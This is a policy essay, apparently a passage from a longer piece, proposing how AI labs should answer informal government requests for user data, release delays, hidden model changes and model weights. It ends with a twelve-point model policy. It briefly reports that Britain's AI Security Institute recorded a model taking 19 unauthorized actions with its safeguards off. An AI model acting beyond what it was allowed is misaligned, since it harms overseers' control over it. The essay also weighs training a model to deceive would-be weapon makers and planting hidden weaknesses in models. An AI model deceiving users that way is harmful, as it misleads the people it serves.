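Independent assessors periodically review GNI's corporate members, and its board then decides whether each one is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's guidelines. The 2021/2022 round covered 11 companies, with 114 interviews and 88 case studies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. All 11 passed. The companies due for review in 2024 and 2025 included Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic (Global Network Initiative, *Assessment FAQ*).

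An assessment would reveal that a lab had no log or let its salespeople answer agencies, but it is much less likely to reveal a secret program. During the assessments described in the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), the companies withheld some material from the assessors by claiming attorney-client privilege. Yahoo passed its assessment and began scanning its users' incoming mail about a year later. A lab has good reason to join GNI, but it still needs directors with security clearances.

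### Staff who object

GNI asks its members for a confidential channel where employees can report violations without punishment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a version of this. Frontier developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors each quarter.

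The law protects only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an email engineer like Yahoo's would probably not be covered. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee who objects to a secret change for the Pentagon might do better to report that the lab has misled the public about its published safety framework, which the same law prohibits.

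California's older whistleblower statute is broader. It covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which would include an illegal handover of chat logs, to a public agency or a superior. New York's labor law offers similar protection. Neither law lets anyone give classified material to a reporter, but cleared staff of intelligence contractors can go to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. The lab should list these routes in its handbook and promise the same protection to every employee who uses the internal channel. But Stamos and Klein did not hear about the requests to their companies until after they had been granted, and the channel is useful only if staff hear beforehand.

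### Answering together

Labs might want to give agencies a common answer so that officials can't play one lab off against another. But competitors who agree to limit what they sell or develop risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must plausibly allege an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. A joint promise to pause cryptography research would be much stronger evidence.

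A government request doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their price scheme. The Court replied that officials who "winked at" it could not grant immunity because Congress had not authorized them to. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement approved by the Attorney General gain a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under it. If the NSA wants several labs to stop the same research, it should use section 708 or find another statute that protects them.

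Without such an agreement, each lab should decide alone and log its own reasons. It should refuse to hear from officials what its rivals have decided, since relaying decisions between competitors can look like collusion. The Army used such a message to win over ITT in 1945. Labs may still lobby Congress together for clearer rules, and each can publish its procedure for the others to copy.

### Speed, rivals and retaliation

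Most non-emergency requests can wait a few days, although officials may object that this procedure is too slow. The FBI, for example, had the San Bernardino phone for more than ten weeks before it went to court. Real emergencies are rare enough for a lab to staff properly, since even OpenAI gets only about one emergency request a week. The lab should set and publish deadlines for answering officials, perhaps two working days for a first reply and ten for a decision. Some requests will fall between an emergency and an ordinary case, and a slow answer to one of them could do harm that nobody outside the agency hears about.

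Officials can also often get models and services from a more willing competitor, as they did when OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. A lab that refuses should therefore not expect to stop the activity, and if that is its only reason for refusing, it may achieve very little. Competitors can't supply the lab's user data, however, because they don't hold its conversations. The availability of competitors also matters less if the request would create a hidden weakness, since the lab's own customers would bear the risk whatever its competitors did.

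The risk of retaliation is the most serious of these objections. A procedure can't prevent retaliation, but it can make a refusal less provocative. The official gets the same questions as everyone else, learns which legal process would allow the lab to agree, and hears what help the lab can give now. Apple's 2016 letter praised the FBI's intentions and listed the help the company had already given, while Amodei's leaked memo about the Pentagon did the opposite.

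The log can also serve as evidence. The long, uncontroversial history of Anthropic's two limits helped persuade Judge Lin, and a log showing that another lab gave the same answer to different agencies and administrations could help that lab in court. Such a log would have helped much less in the D.C. Circuit, which treated the company's motive as irrelevant.

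## Rules for user data, models and weights

Once a lab has decided who answers an agency and how fast, it still has to decide what to answer. The defaults below get stricter as agreeing to a request becomes harder to reverse and harder for outsiders to detect. For example, a lab can quickly end a release delay, but it can't take back chat logs or model weights it has shared. The time limits are suggestions.

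### User data

A lab should not give an agency user data without legal process unless someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already promise roughly this. A lab should follow this rule even though it is unsettled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If the lab wrongly assumes the Act applies, an agency has to get a warrant it may not have needed, but if the lab wrongly assumes the Act doesn't apply, every affected user may have a claim against the lab.

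The rule should cover everything that describes a user, including a chatbot's memory notes, an agent's logs, safety filter scores and whether someone has an account. An official who asks whether a person is a user is therefore requesting a customer record.

The main exceptions are user consent and a lab's reports of attacks on its own systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, if they first remove personal information unrelated to the attack. That law is due to expire on December 11, 2026, under the stopgap spending bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

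A lab can also undermine its own rule by selling data, because agencies can buy it from brokers. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that the Pentagon wanted permission to process commercial data about Americans during its dispute with Anthropic, and that one account listed chatbot queries among that data. A lab should never sell its users' data, and its contracts with suppliers should ban them from reselling it.

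The second rule is that a lab does not search all its users' conversations at an agency's request. Yahoo's 2015 scan covered everyone's incoming mail, and such a tool can be changed to look for something else in minutes. A company that runs a search because an agency asked may also count as the agency's agent, which could let a defendant keep the evidence out of court. But a lab may use an agency's information to protect itself. If officials supply a hacking group's network addresses, the lab can check its logs, close the group's accounts and report the technical details. The agency needs a warrant to get the group's conversations unless an exception applies.

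After Tumbler Ridge, a lab also needs a rule for threats it finds itself. A reasonable threshold is that trained reviewers believe a particular user seriously intends to kill or badly injure someone, even if the user has not named a target, weapon or date, and that waiting for legal process would add to the danger. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account under its stricter 2025 rule. A threshold much lower than the one proposed here would lead to police visits to people who are writing fiction or are in despair.

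Any manager who overrules a reviewer's recommendation to report a user should have to write down why. A report should contain the user's identity and the relevant messages. It should go to an American agency, because the emergency exception for message contents covers only American agencies.

The lab should publish its threshold for reporting people and how many it reports. Officials can argue in public for a lower threshold or pass a law. They should not be able to change it with a phone call, or have a lab recheck a year of old conversations, as Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to do.

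### What a lab may agree to do with its models

| Request | Default answer | Longest period | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Yes | 30 days before release | Agency, model and dates |
| Reduced safeguards, for testing | Yes, on systems the lab controls | Length of the test | That testers had this version |
| Reduced safeguards, for operations | Only under a contract | Term of the contract | How the version differs, and its usage limits |
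| Delay of a release | Yes, for a specific written reason | 14 days, renewable once | Agency, general reason and new date, the same day |
| Secrecy about a finding | Yes, if publishing would help attackers | 90 days, renewable | That it is withholding findings in a named field |
| Pause in research | Rarely, and for a stated task | 30 days | Field and dates, within 90 days |
| Hidden change to behavior | No | None | A standing statement that it has made none |

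Testing is the easiest request to grant because the lab can end it and learn from the results. The written terms should give the lab those results and bar the testers from using the model for operations. Otherwise, analysts could start using a test version in their work without a contract that covers that use. The ban matters most with the NSA, which tests models and breaks into foreign networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

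Testers have good reason to want versions with fewer safeguards, since safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. But the 19 unauthorized actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in July happened with internet access enabled and key safeguards turned off. The lab should keep such tests off the live internet, name the people allowed to run them and log everything.

Agencies may also need fewer safeguards for their daily work, since a filter that stops criminals can also stop an analyst from studying malware. Anthropic met that need with Claude Gov, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian model. A government addendum to Anthropic's usage policy set out what officials could do with it. An official who asks an engineer to switch off a filter for one account is asking for fewer safeguards without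 those terms.

The reason given for delaying a release should be a harm that waiting would reduce, such as an attack on a software flaw that the maker can fix in ten days. A delay with no end date works like a licensing requirement, because officials can keep withholding approval. Two 14-day periods total 28 days, slightly less than the 30 days in the June executive order.

The lab should also keep choosing its own early customers, but listen to objections about particular ones. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access to the newest models, while a White House official said it doesn't approve releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes this as power moving from the companies to the government.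 Three weeks earlier, officials had only asked OpenAI for a limited preview of one model. A lab should publish who had the final say over its list, because otherwise neither the lab nor the government has to answer for it.

Many security researchers give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which is a fair starting point for how long to keep a dangerous finding secret. Replacing a cipher takes far longer, so a lab may have to renew the secrecy period several times, with board approval each time. A pause in research makes sense only while the lab completes a task that has an end, such as moving the work to a more secure network, and the lab should continue its defensive research meanwhile. The reported halt in cryptography work since October would already have exceeded the 30-day limit on pauses.

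### Hidden changes

Labs adjust their models constantly and don't announce every change, so this rule needs a definition of "hidden". A change is hidden if it makes the lab's public description of the model false or misleading in a way that users would care about. A lab that says publicly that its models refuse to help with nerve agents can keep the details of the filter secret. A lab would break the rule if it made a coding assistant write weak encryption for users in one country, or tilted a model's answers about a war, without changing its description of the product.

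A lab can attach an end date, a public notice or a count to every other yes in the table, but not to a hidden change, which works only while nobody outside knows about it. A hidden change would also be unusually dangerous in an AI model. Juniper's intruder had to alter one product, but a coding model with a planted weakness would spread it into the software its users write, where it would remain after the lab fixed the model. The lab would also have to steer its own safety testers away from the planted behavior, and could then miss an accidental fault that looked similar.

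The best argument for hidden changes is the case of Crypto AG, whose rigged encryption machines let American and German intelligence read foreign messages for decades. But agencies can also get warrants, serve Section 702 directives or break into a target's own systems, and these methods don't affect the lab's other users. If a court orders a hidden change, the lab should fight the order. If it loses, it should withdraw the affected feature where it lawfully can, as Apple did in Britain.

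In a hard hypothetical case, the FBI shows a lab's cleared directors convincing evidence that four people are using its model to plan a nerve agent attack. The FBI does not know who they are, and it asks the lab to make the model give plausible but wrong instructions to anyone who asks about that chemical. If the model openly refuses, the plotters may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, whereas wrong instructions might make the attack fail.

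In most versions of this case, the lab has better options than giving wrong instructions, which could reach a doctor treating a poisoning or cause an explosion in an apartment block. It can look for the conversations under its own safety rules, identify the accounts and give the FBI the names that night under the emergency exception. It can also leave the accounts open for a few days while agents get an interception order, since that doesn't change the model.

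If the plotters have hidden their identities and there is no time, though, people could die because a lab refused. The lab should accept that risk and follow the rule, because it can't reliably tell this case from one in which officials are mistaken. In 2016 FBI officials sincerely believed that only Apple could help them, and they were wrong. Any agency with a classified briefing could also use an exception for convincing evidence.

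A lab that wants to allow for this case can announce now that its models may give unreliable answers to people seeking mass-casualty weapons. Attackers could then never trust the model, and ordinary users would know about the policy. However, the lab would have to train a model to deceive people convincingly, which safety researchers have good reason to avoid.

### Model weights

Weights are computer files, so an agency that holds them can copy them at any time, and no test can prove that it has deleted every copy. It can run the model without the lab's logs, filters or usage policy. It can train away the model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. It can pass copies to contractors or other agencies, and the next administration will inherit any it keeps. It can also study the weights for ways around the safeguards, some of which may work on the version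 the public uses. A spy who stole the weights from the agency could do the same.

Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, which limits what a recipient can do with a copy. The copy also falls behind as the lab releases better models, so an old model is much safer to hand over than a new one.

Most agencies that ask for weights can do their work without them:

| Arrangement | What the agency gets | What the lab keeps | Main weakness |
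|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from the lab's servers | Weights, logs and an off switch | The agency must send its questions to the lab |
| Testing on the lab's premises | Close study of the model, under supervision | Weights and logs | Slow, and no use for operations |
| Classified cloud | Use of the model with secret data | Control of the weights, through the cloud provider | The lab may not see how the agency uses it |
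| Copy on the agency's computers | Nearly everything the lab has | Its contract rights | The lab can't check or recall the copy |

The usual compromise is to run the model in a classified cloud. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work, partly through Palantir. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

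Officials can also ask the cloud company for the weights. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, since Amazon raised the alarm about Fable. A lab's contract should require its provider to tell the lab about any request for the weights and to refuse it unless the law compels it to comply.

No public report shows a government informally asking a lab for a copy of its weights in 2025 or 2026. The clearest known transfer happened under an announced agreement. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of its o3 model, according to a Vox story excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.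 In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

Other requests came close to demanding weights. Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic adapt its model, but reports of his ultimatum mention no demand for weights. In June officials urged Meta to share its models for review. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) does not specify whether that included the weights. Under the unpublished August framework, models under review reportedly stay in secure facilities. If the government runs those facilities, labs may already be handing over copies of their models for up to 30 days. A classified request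 for weights could also have stayed secret.

A lab should hand over weights only if all of these conditions hold:

- A signed contract or a statutory order names the agency, the model, the machines and the purpose.
- The full board approves, after its cleared directors have read any classified terms.
- The agency protects the copy at least as well as the lab protects its own. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, list audits, incident reports and independent penetration testing (hired experts trying to break in) among the ways to hold labs to security standards. The same checks suit an agency that holds a lab's weights.
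- The terms ban further copies, transfers and retraining beyond the stated purpose, and list prohibited uses.
- The copy has an end date, and cleared lab staff watch the agency delete it.
- The lab announces the transfer. OpenAI and Los Alamos both did, although the work was on nuclear weapons.

None of this lets the lab recall a copy that an agency secretly keeps. The lab's remaining leverage is that the agency will want the next model.

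Labs can secure limits on use more easily if they offer something in exchange. According to The Decoder, Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA in return for a binding promise not to use it on unclassified commercial data on Americans. The Pentagon refused, but the offer was sensible because it allowed use where a court supervises the surveillance and barred it where the law sets few limits.

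### The Defense Production Act

If a company refuses a request, the official may mention the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to make the company adapt its model "without any safeguards". An expert quoted by Courthouse News said nobody had ever used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The administration apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare.

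Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the law's first title contains two powers. One lets the government jump the queue, so that a company fills its orders first. Agencies use this power regularly. The other lets the president make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. What the government could get from a lab depends on whether it is demanding an existing product or a new one:

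1. Faster access to the model everyone else uses is well within the law.
2. The same model without the lab's contractual limits is contested. The government can call it the same product on different terms, and the lab can reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.
3. A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks much more like a new product. Forcing a lab to make one would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because training decisions may count as editorial choices.
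4. A copy of the weights is a case that Rozenshtein does not discuss, but his test applies. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for "an item not supplied". A lab that has never given its weights to a customer can use that argument. OpenAI would find it harder after Los Alamos.

The government probably can't use the Act to seize weights outright. The Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorized it. Congress could pass a statute that allows seizure. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of the most advanced AI.

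The Act could also affect releases. Another Lawfare article, on whether a president could require testing before launch, names the Act as one of three candidate laws and dismisses the other two fairly quickly. President Trump said in September that the Act and other existing laws already let him deal with AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

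Rozenshtein points out that the threat can work without an order because a lab can't be sure how a court would rule. The lab should respond by asking for a written order, which gives it a text to challenge. Section 707 of the Act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order, but not for doing a favor. Refusing a valid order can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, so the usual course is to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency stay. If the order covers model weights, the lab should go to court before it delivers anything, because winning later would not get the copy back.

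The stopgap bill extended most of these powers only to December 11, 2026. It became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If Congress lets the powers lapse, an official who cites them will be making an informal request. The provisions on voluntary agreements and damages do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so labs could still use section 708 to agree on a joint pause.

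A House bill would renew the Act to 2031 but allow orders under the first title only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the limit would be weaker than it sounds.

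### Other governments, and the next request

A lab should sort a foreign request the same way, by asking which law would punish a refusal. In the European Union, that may be the AI Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defense think tank RUSI. A friendly email from that office may precede a binding demand, so the lab should ask which article of the Act the office is relying on.

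In China there is hardly any line between a request and an order. The Cairo Review describes officials steering companies through registration rules, security reviews, access to computing power and "administrative guidance", so even a suggestion can put real pressure on a company. A lab should not keep user data or weights in any country where it couldn't safely refuse a government request for them. Sending weights to a foreign government may require an American export license.

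Governments can also make conflicting requests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

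A head start of up to 14 days is reasonable if the lab tells the British institute about it. A standing American veto would be a mistake, because the British testers have found dangerous behavior that the lab needs to know about. If the lab accepts a veto from Washington, it will also find it harder to refuse one from London.

Labs face the same problem at home. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with three other labs while it pressed Anthropic in February. Any term one lab accepted became easier to demand from the others. RUSI argues that labs without a shared standard are more exposed because each negotiates alone. Even without one, each lab can publish its terms. Before agreeing to a request, decision-makers should ask whether they would also agree if the next president made it, and if it concerned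 next year's model.

### Four requests worked through

Suppose an FBI agent phones a lab at 9:40 p.m. because a man's sister says he has been telling a chatbot that he will shoot people at his former workplace in the morning. The lab's lawyer calls back through the FBI's switchboard and gets the emergency form. Staff open the account and find messages about the workplace and a rifle. By 11:30 the lab has released those messages and the man's name, address and recent login locations, but not the other 14 months of his chats. If staff had found only angry messages about the job, the lab should still have released them with his name and address, because the sister's account is also evidence and the law requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. If the agent instead suspected the man of passing secrets to a foreign government, and nobody was in physical danger, the lab should refuse, preserve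 the records if asked and wait for a warrant.

Suppose that four days before a launch, the Office of the National Cyber Director asks a lab for a two-week delay because the new model can find flaws in software that runs water systems, and the software's maker needs time to fix them. The lab agrees. That afternoon it announces the delay, the agency that asked for it and the new launch date, and it gives the maker access to the model at once. On day 10 it asks whether officials have evidence that would justify more time. If they don't, it launches on day 14. If officials ask the lab to blame the delay on a technical problem, it declines, because that would be lying to its customers. If they cite only unspecified "concerns", it gives them 72 hours to provide a reason rather than refusing outright, which Fable shows is risky.

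A military command asks for the weights of the lab's newest model to run on a classified network. The lab says no and offers to host the model on a classified cloud instead. The command replies that it needs the model on ships that lose contact with any cloud for weeks, which is a real need that hosted access can't meet. The lab proposes providing last year's model under a contract that meets every condition above, and takes the proposal to the board. This might take three months, and the command may buy from a competitor instead. If officials cite the Defense Production Act, the lab asks for the order and prepares to go to court.

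An intelligence agency asks a lab for a secret daily report on every user who asks how to grow a certain bacterium. The lab refuses. Granting the request would mean searching all users, which would be illegal if the Stored Communications Act applies. The search would also work badly. Suppose the lab has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The agency would receive about 100,000 names, and all but ten would belong to students, nurses and curious people. The lab can instead offer to learn from the agency what dangerous questions look like, improve its own filters and report anyone who meets its published threshold. If the agency has a particular suspect, it can get legal process for that person's account.

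### A model policy

A lab could publish the following page as it stands and fill in its own numbers.

1. This policy applies to every government. The company obeys valid legal demands or challenges them in court. It treats everything else as a request that it may refuse.
2. The company gives no government any user's data without legal process, except with the user's consent, to report an attack on its own systems, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.
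3. The company does not search its users' conversations because a government asked, and does not sell user data.
4. The company reports a user to the authorities on its own initiative only if trained reviewers believe that the user seriously intends to kill or badly injure someone and that waiting would add to the danger.
5. Governments may test models before release for up to 30 days, on systems the company controls. The company provides versions with fewer safeguards only for testing or under a written contract.
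6. The company may delay a release for 14 days, renewable once, if an agency gives a specific written reason. It announces the delay the same day.
7. The company may withhold a dangerous research finding for 90 days at a time. It may pause research for up to 30 days for a stated task. It discloses the field and the dates of any pause within 90 days.
8. The company never secretly changes how a model behaves at a government's request. If a law or court compels such a change, the company will challenge it and, if it loses, withdraw the affected feature where the law allows.
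9. The company transfers model weights only under a contract or statutory order, after a vote of the full board, with audited security, limits on use, an end date and a public announcement.
10. Every agreement expires after 90 days unless it sets another date. The people who approved it must approve any renewal.
11. Twice a year the company publishes how many requests it received, granted and refused, by type, as far as the law allows. It includes requests that cited no legal power.
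12. Any employee may object to a request through a confidential channel without punishment. The board reviews this policy every year and publishes any change before it takes effect.
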